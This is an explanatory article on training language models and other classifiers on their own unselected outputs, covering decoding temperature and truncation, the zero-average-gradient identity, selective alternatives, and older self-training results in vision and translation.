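# Training a Model on Its Own Unselected Outputs

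## What does it mean to train a model on its own unselected outputs?

Self-training means training a model on labels or answers that the model itself, or an earlier copy of it, produced. The practice goes back to pattern-recognition machines of the 1960s, and engineers have since applied it to image classifiers, speech recognisers, translation systems and large language models. Most versions use a test, a human reviewer or a confidence score to select the answers that are good enough to learn from. Unselected self-training adds every answer the model generates to the training set, without weighting any of them by quality.

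A model trained this way gets no new facts or corrections. It can still improve, but results are mixed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) found in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that six language models wrote better programs after training on their own unchecked solutions. About a month later, Lee and Liang at Stanford (2026) reported a similar run in *Self-Verified Distillation*, but their model got worse at coding.

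Researchers collect a set of prompts, ignoring any answers that come with them, and have the model respond to each one. They keep every response and fine-tune the model on the pairs of prompt and response. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Zhang and colleagues sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems and trained the model on all of them except empty answers and one-line stubs. They never ran the programs, and they used no reference solutions and no second model.

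### What the model samples and what training fits

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" some model gives 60% to Canberra, 30% to Sydney, 8% to Melbourne and 2% to Perth. (The figures are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of entries.)

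Temperature and truncation both affect which tokens a model samples. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either the k most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a given total (top-p).

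| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.8 | T = 2, top-p 0.8 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60.0% | 78.8% | 44.3% | 66.7% | 48.3% | 100% |
| Sydney | 30.0% | 19.7% | 31.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 8.0% | 1.4% | 16.2% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Perth | 2.0% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The software that Zhang and colleagues used applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and then draws a token. Because temperature comes first, the same top-p of 0.8 keeps two cities at T = 1 and three at T = 2, where the distribution is flatter and it takes more words to reach 80%. If the temperature is below 0.00001, the software skips the draw and takes the most likely token.

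The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to a fixed set of target texts. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

and training adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss over all the pairs smaller. If the target is "Sydney", the model above pays −log 0.3, or about 1.2; if the target is "Canberra", it pays about 0.5. Over many targets, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Each column of the table is therefore a destination, the distribution that SFT pushes the model towards when the labels come from those settings. With one answer per prompt no single prompt shows these shares, but they build up over thousands of similar contexts.

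The first column shows the model's current probabilities. Training on outputs sampled at T = 1 without truncation leaves these unchanged on average, so they are a fixed point. The columns for T = 0.5, for truncation at T = 1 and for the most likely word show sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs that were already likely. Raising the temperature and truncating together lowers the probability of Canberra and eliminates Perth. Zhang and colleagues mostly use settings of this kind in their method, which they call simple self-distillation. None of these effects depends on Canberra being correct. If Canberra and Sydney were swapped in the table, every setting would work the same way, but the most likely answer would be wrong.

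### The choices that define a variant

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were a true label. The first choice is how to produce it. A greedy label takes the most probable output, or the most probable token at each step, with no random sampling. These can differ for long answers, because a likely first word can lead into an unlikely sentence. Translation researchers often compromise with beam search, which builds several candidate sentences in parallel and returns the best-scoring one. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) made most of their labels with a beam of five candidates, and also tried sampled labels. They point out that beam search, unlike sampling, gives a biased estimate of what the model would produce on average.

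Writers use "greedy" in several senses. In "greedy label" it describes how the label was generated, but some writers also call a learner greedy when it accepts every label it generates. These two senses are independent. Zhang and colleagues sample all their labels and accept practically all of them, and one could equally well generate greedy labels and discard half. *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models* (2021) uses "greedy incremental selection" for a selective method, which chooses unlabelled examples by the entropy (the spread) of the model's predictions. "Naive self-training" also has more than one meaning. Lee and Liang use it in discussing a model that learns from its own mistakes because it lacks a reliable check, whereas Zhang and colleagues reserve it for sampling at T = 1 without truncation.

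Labels can also be hard or soft. A hard label gives one answer, while a soft label gives the probability of each possible answer. In the example, a soft label would give the student the probabilities 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent instead of the single word "Canberra". *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023), which deals with image classifiers, cites earlier findings that soft labels work better because the student overfits less to wrong labels. A language model has too many possible complete answers to list in a soft label, but training on many sampled hard labels has about the same effect on average, unlike training on many greedy labels.

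Methods also differ in the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues label and train once, while He and colleagues repeat the cycle three times. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives one to ten rounds as the usual range in earlier work on language models. Many rounds raise the risk of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare outputs and later quality. Each round can continue from the latest model or start again from the original. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) notes that two selective methods, STaR and ReST-EM, return to the original model every round and train it on the data accumulated so far. Errors can therefore build up in the data but not in the weights.

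Within a round, a frozen copy of the model, called the "teacher", usually generates the labels. The copy being trained is the "student", and the two are identical at the start. Alternatively, the model can relabel the data as it trains. In speech recognition, *slimIPL Language Model Free Iterative Pseudo Labeling* reports that regenerating hard labels after every iteration made training diverge, and its method keeps a cache of labels to prevent this.

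The last choice is whether to keep human data in training. Classic self-training keeps it. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, write the objective as the loss on the human-labelled examples plus a weighted loss on the pseudo-labelled ones, where the weight sets how much the pseudo-labels count. In translation, He and colleagues train on pseudo-labels first and real translations afterwards. A gain in either set-up may be partly due to the human labels, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of unselected outputs than a gain from training on a model's own text alone.

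| Work | Labels | Rounds | Human answers in training | Answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Beam search, with sampling as a comparison | Three | Yes, after the pseudo-labels | None in the main setting |
| Zhang and colleagues | One sample per prompt, T from 0.8 to 1.6 depending on the model | One | No | Empty answers, one-line stubs |
| Lee and Liang, unfiltered runs | One, four or eight samples per prompt, T = 0.8, top-p 0.95 | One | No | Malformed answers |

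### Methods that do select

Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic question eight times. Five responses give 42 as the final answer, and three give 36, which is correct. Unselected self-training trains the model on all eight responses.

Rejection sampling keeps only answers that pass some check. If the check is whether an answer matches the reference, the three 36s are kept. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) applies this to written-out reasoning by training on the rationales that lead to the right final answer. ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues, 2023) samples answers, filters them with a yes-or-no signal, fine-tunes on those that pass, and repeats the process a few times. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes it, a rule-based program compares each sampled answer with a reference solution and returns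 a number, and training maximises the expected value of that number. All eight answers can contribute to training, but with different weights, so the model becomes more likely to answer 36 and less likely to answer 42.

These are all forms of external selection, which chooses or weights answers using information from outside the model, such as tests, reference answers, people or a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers). Internal selection uses the model's own signals. Majority voting, the simplest kind, would keep the five wrong answers in the example and discard the right ones. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023) used voting to choose the reasoning that a 540-billion-parameter model then trained on. Lee and Liang instead have the model judge each proposed solution in three stages. It reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the original,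 then checks the facts and logic, then checks correctness. Each stage is repeated up to five times, and a single negative vote rejects the solution.

Unselected self-training is the natural control for any of these filtered methods. If a filtered run beats the original model by ten points and an unfiltered run on the same prompts beats it by eight, the filter accounts for only two of the ten points. Without the unfiltered run, nobody can tell how much the filter contributed. Lee and Liang included one, which revealed their coding failure.

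### Early history

Both the selective and unselective versions go back decades. In 1965 Scudder analysed an "untaught" pattern-recognition machine that used its own output in place of a teacher. He showed that it does not converge to the ideal detector for the unknown pattern, but that in practical cases it performs almost as well as a machine with a teacher. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) used untagged text to train a program to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The program relied on a word's tendency to keep one sense within a document and one sense beside a given neighbouring word, and its accuracy exceeded 96%. He et al. cite Yarowsky's work as an example of choosing labels by confidence. Lee's "Pseudo-Label" method of 2013 brought self-labelling into deep learning. The confidence threshold that many people associate with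 Lee's method seems to have come later, since *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) describes it as an addition that another group had also made.

### Selection that enters unnoticed

Strictly speaking, both 2026 experiments select their outputs. Zhang and colleagues remove empty answers and stubs. Lee and Liang remove incomplete reasoning and answers with no final result, even in the runs they label "no filter". An answer that hits their limit of 32,768 tokens is incomplete by definition, so their rule probably removes long attempts at hard problems more often than short attempts at easy ones. How much a format rule removes also depends on the sampling. In one stress test, at T = 2 without truncation, Zhang and colleagues kept everything, and about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, so a rule against malformed answers would have removed most of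 that training set.

The order in which a model labels examples can also be a form of selection. In the classic algorithm that Amini and colleagues describe, the model labels the examples it is most confident about, retrains, and moves on to the rest. Even if this continues until every example has a label, the process is still selective, because the confident labels came first and shaped all the later ones.

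People also choose the prompts. Lee and Liang took theirs from an existing collection of reasoning problems. They didn't use the answers that came with the problems, but their training still depended on someone's judgement that these were good problems. The starting models' weights also carry the effects of earlier selection, because both groups began with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason.

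Finally, researchers have to decide which version of the trained model to report. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Zhang and colleagues searched over training and evaluation temperatures on LiveCodeBench v6, the same 131 programming problems they used for their main result. For one model, they also plot the best score across checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Lee and Liang were stricter about checkpoints, which they chose using separate validation problems. However, their mid-sized model gained 4.4 points on LiveCodeBench v6 with one fixed recipe and 6.7 with the filter settings that scored best on that same test. Part of that difference may be a real improvement rather than a result of picking the highest score.

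Selecting a checkpoint by its test score differs from filtering the data. Picking one checkpoint out of ten passes on about 3.3 bits of information about the test, whereas keeping or dropping each of 10,000 answers can pass on up to 10,000 bits. Choosing a checkpoint can hardly teach a model to program, but it can easily add a point or two to the published score. On a test of 131 problems, each problem is worth about three-quarters of a point.

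## What does a model learn from labels it already predicts?

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three candidates for the next token, A, B and C. It samples a label at temperature 1 without truncation, and training then makes that label a little more likely. Over many draws the changes cancel exactly, because A is drawn more often but C moves further when drawn.

### Why the average update is zero

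A language model computes a score, or logit, for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. SFT moves the scores along the gradient, the direction that raises the label's log-probability fastest. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) shows that this gradient is 1 minus the model's probability for the sampled token, and 0 minus the model's probability for each other token.

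| Sampled label | How often | Push on A's score | Push on B's score | Push on C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A's score, the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.

The cancellation does not depend on these numbers. Write p(y) for the probability of label y, ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and Σ for a sum over all possible labels. The gradient of log p(y) is ∇p(y) divided by p(y), so averaging over the model's own samples gives

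Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to one, so changing the weights cannot alter their sum. Zhang and colleagues use this derivation to explain why naive self-training, in their sense of the term, has no learning signal. The label y can be one token or a whole answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) applies the identity to whole answers, assuming a finite set of them so that the gradient and the sum can be swapped. The identity requires that the labels come from the same probabilities that training adjusts, and that every label counts equally.

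The loss stays above zero. In the example it averages about 0.90, the entropy of the model's distribution. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the SFT loss into two parts: the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the labels' distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here they match from the start, so 0.90 is already the lowest possible loss.

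### The same result in terms of rewards

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning follows the average of r(y) ∇log p(y) over sampled answers, where r(y) is the reward for answer y. If every answer gets a reward of 1, this is SFT on the model's own samples, an equivalence that Huang and colleagues state directly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise treats ordinary SFT as the case where all positive rewards equal +1. A formula in *Sample What You Say* (2026) covers any reward:

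average of r(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ r(y) ∇p(y).

A constant reward factors out of the sum, and the remaining sum is zero. Giving every answer a reward of 5 or −1 therefore has no more effect on average than giving every answer a reward of 1.

A filter gives a reward of 1 to answers that pass and 0 to the rest. The right-hand side then becomes the gradient of the total probability of passing, which is usually not zero. If only B passes, the average push on the three scores is 0.3 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1), or (−0.18, +0.21, −0.03), so B's score rises and the others fall. Training only on the answers that pass pushes the scores in the same direction. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that the two gradients differ only by a factor equal to the share of answers that passed. Huang and colleagues add that a 0/1 reward does not change the relative odds of the passing answers.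 If both B and C pass, the target is (0, 0.75, 0.25), and B is still three times as likely as C.

Some training choices add a reward unintentionally. A length limit, for example, acts as a 0/1 reward for finishing within the limit. Averaging the loss over each answer's tokens can also add a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, defines the SFT loss this way, while many other accounts use a sum. Averaging gives each token in a 200-token answer half the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. This is equivalent to a reward of one divided by the length, so by the formula above, the average update favours shorter answers. Dividing instead by the total number of tokens in a large batch mostly avoids this, because one answer hardly changes the total.

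### What the average leaves out

A training step uses a limited number of labels, so its update is rarely zero. With a single label, the push is the row for that label in the first table. Huang and colleagues show that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent answers in the step. The standard deviation of the push on A's score is 0.49 with one label and 0.049 with a hundred. A soft label would remove this noise at this token, because the push would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) minus itself, which is zero.

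The cancellation is also exact only for the quantities that training adjusts directly. If each step moves the scores by a tenth of the push, A's probability becomes 0.615 after drawing A, 0.573 after B and 0.585 after C. The weighted average is 0.5998, slightly below 0.6. One such step makes no practical difference, but over many rounds the noise can accumulate and shift the model towards fewer options.

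Reusing a dataset matters more. The zero average holds for fresh labels, but a dataset's labels are fixed, so repeated passes move the model towards the frequencies that happened to come up. Ten labels from the example contain no C about 35% of the time. If they are seven As and three Bs, the loss is lowest at (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the model gets closer to that with every pass. If the dataset has only one sampled answer per prompt, that answer has a frequency of 100% for its prompt, and a model could eventually memorise it.

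Zhang and colleagues trained their instruct models on about 10,000 answers for 2,500 steps, with 32 sequences per step. That is roughly eight passes if each sequence held one answer, and more if they packed in several. They trained their "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for 300 steps, or about one pass. The instruct models therefore had more opportunity to learn particular texts, in addition to any average effect of the sampling settings.

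The optimiser can also break the cancellation. The derivation by Huang and colleagues assumes plain gradient descent, where the update is proportional to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were. AdamW also usually pulls the weights slightly towards zero, whatever the labels are. The effect of the rescaling is easiest to see in an extreme optimiser that uses only the sign of each push. C's score would go down nine times out of ten and up once, by the same amount each time, so it would fall on average. B's score would also fall, and A's would rise. AdamW averages over many labels and several steps, which makes the pushes more symmetric and the effect much smaller, but doesn't guarantee that the effect disappears. Huang and colleagues also list the limited numerical precision of the weights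 as a source of noise.

Labels generated by a frozen copy of the model match the student's distribution only until the student's first update. Suppose noise moves the student from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). The labels still follow the old distribution, so the average push is the old distribution minus the new one, (−0.05, +0.05, 0), which points back to the start. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* describes the same correction as a weight on each label from another model, equal to the label's probability under that model divided by its probability under the student. Here B gets a weight of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and A gets about 0.92.

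Frozen labels can therefore work as an anchor. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training Qwen3-8B on internal documents. To preserve the model's behaviour as an assistant, the company mixed in chat answers sampled from the original Qwen3-8B. These preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did. Labels that the current model writes at each step provide no anchor, and (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) is as much a fixed point as the original distribution.

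### Labels that carry a signal

If the labels come from a distribution q, the average push on the scores is q − p, where p is the model's own distribution. Sampling at T = 1 and rewarding each token in proportion to q/p would give the same average push, so every decoding setting has an equivalent reward.

| How the labels are made | Target (A, B, C) | First average push | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
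| T = 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| T = 0.5 | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | (+0.18, −0.10, −0.08) | (1.30, 0.65, 0.22) |
| T = 2 | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) | (−0.13, +0.03, +0.09) | (0.79, 1.11, 1.93) |
| T = 1, top-p 0.85 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (+0.07, +0.03, −0.10) | (1.11, 1.11, 0) |
| Greedy | (1, 0, 0) | (+0.40, −0.30, −0.10) | (1.67, 0, 0) |

Suppose a model gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and rescales them to add up to one. The odds of A over B rise from 2:1 to 4:1. If the model learns this target completely and then repeats the process, the odds become 16:1 and the distribution is about (0.94, 0.06, 0.00). A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which nearly doubles C's probability after rescaling.

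Top-p at 0.85 removes C and leaves the odds between A and B at 2:1. Repeating it changes nothing more, because A's probability is now only 0.67, below the 0.85 threshold, so top-p always keeps B. Greedy labels are the limit as the temperature goes to zero. Every label is A, and the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches 1. Training never reaches this target, because that would take an infinite gap between the scores, though the gradients become very small. For every row, the learning rate and number of steps determine how far a real model moves towards the target.

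The equivalent rewards depend only on the model's probabilities, not on which token is correct. If B is correct, two rounds of training on labels sampled at T = 0.5 cut its probability from 0.30 to 0.06, and fully learning greedy labels cuts it to zero. If C is correct, only the labels sampled at T = 2 raise its probability.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose the model's probabilities are well calibrated across many contexts like this one, so that A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Sampling at T = 1 picks the right token 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. This rises to 53% after one fully learned round at T = 0.5, to 58% after two rounds, and to 60% after training on greedy labels. The original model could reach 60% without further training by always choosing its most likely token, so in this case training adds no knowledge and only makes a decoding choice permanent.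 Where the most likely token is usually wrong, the same change lowers accuracy.

### Why greedy tokens need not make the most probable answer

Now suppose each answer has two tokens. After A, the model has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B, it has two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After C, it has only one. Choosing the most likely token at each step gives A followed by its 0.4 continuation, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But the most probable whole answer is B followed by its 0.9 continuation, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

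*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, makes the same point in general terms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which choosing the second-best token at the second step produces a more probable sequence (0.054) than the greedy one. A label that maximises the probability of each token can therefore train a model towards a different answer from a label that maximises the probability of the whole answer. In the two-token example, one label would train the model to start with A and the other to start with B.

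Temperature has the same ambiguity. Applying T = 0.5 token by token makes the model start with A 78% of the time. Applying it to the six whole answers, by squaring their probabilities and rescaling, gives A only 59% and B 36%, because A's probability is spread over three answers of middling probability. Standard decoding software works token by token, so it can favour an opening that has no especially likely continuation. At T = 1 the two methods agree, because sampling token by token draws whole answers with their correct probabilities.

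### Training and evaluation temperatures multiply

Whoever uses the trained model has to choose a temperature again. Suppose the student has learned its target perfectly and the labels involved no truncation. Its probabilities are then proportional to p raised to the power 1/T_train. Decoding at T_eval raises them to a further power:

(p^(1/T_train))^(1/T_eval) = p^(1/(T_train × T_eval)).

The rescaling constants cancel, so the student behaves like the original model at the product of the two temperatures. A model that has fully learned labels from T = 2 gives the original (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when decoded at T = 0.5. Two rounds of training at 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.25, which is why the second round gave the fourth powers of the original probabilities.

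It also means that a perfectly fitted student gains nothing from temperature alone, since the original model would produce the same outputs if sampled at the product of the training and evaluation temperatures. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-30B-Instruct, using five training temperatures between 0.5 and 2 and evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Without truncation of the training samples, a quadratic curve in the product accounted for about 75% of the variation in coding scores, with its peak near 1.2. This supports the rule as a good approximation, and the remaining variation could come from test noise, incomplete fitting and the optimiser effects above. When they truncated the training samples, the scores no longer fell on one curve because removing tokens has its own effect, although the temperatures still multiply within the set of tokens that remain.

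### The three-part loss

Zhang and colleagues derive a three-part loss for labels made with both temperature and truncation. In the three-option example with T = 2 and top-p 0.8, the temperature gives probabilities of (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). A and B together reach 0.81, so truncation removes C, and rescaling the other two gives the target q = (0.59, 0.41, 0).

Let S be the set of tokens that survive, here A and B. Let K be the total probability that the student gives to S, and p_S the student's probabilities rescaled within S. The loss at this token is exactly

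−log K + (1 − T) H(p_S) + T × KL(q ‖ p_S at temperature T) + a constant.

The kept-mass term, −log K, is zero only when the student puts all its probability on S. In the example, K starts at 0.9. The term pushes down each excluded token's score with a strength equal to that token's current probability, so the push on C starts at 0.10. The push never quite stops, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as persistent pressure on unlikely tokens. But it weakens quickly, falling to a tenth of its initial strength once C's probability is down to 1%.

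The reshaping term contains H, the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, which measures how evenly probability is spread within S. For T = 2, H equals 2 log(√a + √b), where a and b are the rescaled probabilities of A and B. H is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when a and b are equal. At temperatures above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so a more even distribution lowers the loss. Below 1, the factor is positive and training sharpens the distribution. At T = 1 the term disappears. The method differs from training that minimises ordinary entropy directly, because H applies only within S and its order changes with T.

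The alignment term starts at zero, because at that point the student is still the original model and tempering it reproduces the target. As the student flattens, tempering it a second time gives something flatter than q, and the term grows. It stops the reshaping before A and B become equally likely. In numbers:

| Part of the loss | At the start | At the target |
|---|---|---|
| Kept mass | 0.105 | 0 |
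| Reshaping | −0.664 | −0.686 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.007 |
| Constant | 1.357 | 1.357 |
| Total | 0.798 | 0.678 |

Most of the 0.12 improvement comes from removing C. With T = 1 and no truncation, K is always 1 and the reshaping term is zero, so only the alignment term remains. This term is the same anchor to the frozen copy as before, and it starts at its minimum.

The same settings have a different effect where the model is nearly certain, as at a position with probabilities (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). At T = 2 these become roughly (0.80, 0.12, 0.08). The top token alone reaches the 0.8 threshold, so truncation removes the other two and the target is (1, 0, 0). The model becomes more confident at this position, while A and B move closer together at the uncertain one. Zhang and colleagues call a confident position a "lock", such as a place in a program where the syntax allows only one sensible token,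 and an uncertain one a "fork", where several tokens could each begin a workable solution. Raising the temperature without truncation would flatten both. They propose that the different effects on locks and forks explain why their models got better at coding. The benefit depends on the useful tokens being among the likely ones, since truncation removes an unlikely token such as C even when it is correct.

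Zhang and colleagues also argue that, in general, no single decoding setting on the original model could match the student at both locks and forks. Their argument covers decoders that apply temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order, but not decoders that apply them twice. If the student fit the training distribution perfectly, its probabilities would be the original model's after the training-time settings. Anyone could compute those probabilities at each token, apply the evaluation-time settings, and get the student's behaviour without training. Running the original model that way would show how much of a measured gain comes from combining the two sets of settings, and how much from training itself.

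## Why did self-labelling help image, speech and translation models?

In older work on images, speech and translation, engineers usually had a small set of human-labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. They trained a teacher model on the labelled examples, used it to label the others, and trained a student model on the result. These pseudo-labels contained no information that the teacher lacked, but the unlabelled inputs were new, and they showed where inputs cluster and where there are gaps. A student can learn from this structure if it has to reproduce the labels under harder conditions than the teacher had when labelling.

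### When noise corrects errors and when it keeps them

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using a single measurement. A hundred cats are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and a hundred dogs from 6 to 10. After training on a few human-labelled examples, the classifier puts its boundary at 3.2, so it mislabels 20 cats as dogs. A student model that simply fits these labels copies the boundary and all 20 errors.

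Now suppose that training randomly shifts each animal's measurement by up to 0.5 in either direction but keeps its label. The student gets one penalty point for each label that differs from its prediction, and one for each animal that a shift could move across its boundary. Keeping the boundary at 3.2 gives 25 points, because 25 cats lie within 0.5 of it. Moving it to 5 gives only 20, one for each wrong label, so the student moves its boundary into the gap and corrects every error.

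| Teacher's boundary | Cats labelled "dog" | Largest shift | Cost of staying | Cost of moving to 5 | Cheapest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 25 | 20 | All errors corrected |
| 2.8 | 30 | 0.5 | 25 | 30 | All errors kept |
| 2.8 | 30 | 1 | 50 | 30 | All errors corrected |
| 2.8 | 30 | 2 | 80 | 80 | Everything labelled "dog", at a cost of 70 |

In the second row, the teacher makes ten more mistakes and the student keeps them all. The next round of labelling produces the same labels, so repeating the process doesn't help. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues describe this confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. They reduced it in image classifiers by blending pairs of training images and putting a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised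 Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the bias worsens as human labels get scarcer, and that accurate labels help most early in training.

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used a teacher model to label 300 million images. They then trained a student on these and the human-labelled images, adding noise by distorting the pictures and randomly disabling parts of the network. After several rounds, accuracy on ImageNet reached 88.4%, 2 points above the previous best. The student was also larger than the teacher, so the labels and noise may not account for the whole gain.

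### What a guarantee requires

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a student can correct its teacher under two main assumptions. They call two inputs neighbours if small distortions could make them identical. The expansion assumption is that any small group of inputs from one class, taken together with its neighbours in that class, has at least c times the probability of the group alone. A small group of mislabelled cat images therefore has many correctly labelled cat images as neighbours. The separation assumption is that small distortions change the true class of at most a small fraction μ of inputs.

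The theorem also requires c to be above 3 and the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class. The best student under a loss that penalises both disagreement with the labels and sensitivity to distortion then has an error of at most

2/(c − 1) × the teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If c is 6, μ is negligible and the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, the student's error is at most 4%. In the cat-and-dog example with shifts of 0.5, the guarantee applies only if the teacher mislabels fewer than one cat in eight. The student did correct 20 errors out of 100, but the theorem must hold for the worst possible arrangement of errors.

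Expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur, and a training set is too sparse to show it. To check whether the assumption is realistic, Wei and colleagues therefore searched an image generator's outputs and found correctly classified neighbours for images that a classifier got wrong.

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) study inputs that change over time. They trained a classifier to label the gender of students in high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935. Its accuracy on portraits from 1969 to 1973 was 75%, and self-training directly on those later portraits raised it only to 77%. Self-training on portraits from the years in between, in chronological order, raised it to 84%. Their theorem requires each shift to be smaller than the margin that the classifier keeps between its boundary and the data. Even then, the loss can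 double at each step in the worst case, and it can also double in one round when the inputs don't shift.

Kumar and colleagues found that the student needs both hard labels and regularisation, such as dropout, which randomly disables units of the network during training. On gradually rotated handwritten digits, accuracy was 84% with both, 44% when soft labels replaced hard ones, and 46% without regularisation. With soft labels, the student starts at the fixed point described earlier. With hard labels but no regularisation, it can lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which makes it more confident without changing any prediction. These runs dropped the 10% of images with the least confident predictions, but Kumar and colleagues report similar findings without that filter.

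*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2005) describes an older method, which adds the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled inputs to the loss. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99/1 prediction about 0.06, so the extra term favours boundaries that pass through gaps in the data, where few inputs get uncertain predictions. The method resembles self-training on soft labels, but it sharpens the predictions because the labels change along with the model. It has the same loophole, since larger scores also reduce entropy.

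### Translation

A translation model's label is a whole sentence, and a weak model makes mistakes in nearly every sentence. He and colleagues tested whether self-training still works despite these mistakes. They trained a baseline model on 100,000 English–German sentence pairs from the WMT 2014 dataset and used it to translate the other 3.8 million English sentences. They then trained a student model, first on all of these translations and then on the human ones.

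BLEU measures translation quality by scoring the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The baseline scored 15.6. A student that started from scratch scored 16.8 after training on the pseudo-labels and 17.9 after further training on the human translations. After three rounds, the total gain over the baseline was about 3 points.

A fresh start might have led to better weights by chance, so He and colleagues also started the student from the baseline's weights. The student still gained 1.9 points, although the zero-gradient identity predicts no change. He and colleagues then varied two features of the set-up that break the identity's conditions. Beam search favours high-probability sentences, and dropout affects the student during training but not the teacher during labelling.

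| Labels and noise during pseudo-label training | BLEU after pseudo-labels | BLEU after human translations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no pseudo-labels | – | 15.6 |
| Sampled labels, no dropout | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search, no dropout | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Sampled labels, dropout | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search, dropout | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Beam search, input noise, no dropout | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Beam search, input noise, dropout | 16.6 | 19.3 |

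Sampling without dropout comes closest to meeting the identity's conditions, and its score of 15.5 is almost the same as the baseline's. Beam search improves the score only slightly, and dropout improves it more. The input noise deletes, masks and shuffles words in the English sentence, but the student still has to produce the translation that the teacher wrote for the unaltered sentence. With both dropout and input noise, the score rises by 3.7 points after one round.

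New inputs also helped. The final score was only 16.0 when the model trained on its own translations of the original 100,000 English sentences, with the same noise added to the English. A different 100,000 sentences raised the score to 16.6, and all 3.8 million raised it to 19.3. Too much noise eliminated the benefit, as in the last row of the cat-and-dog table.

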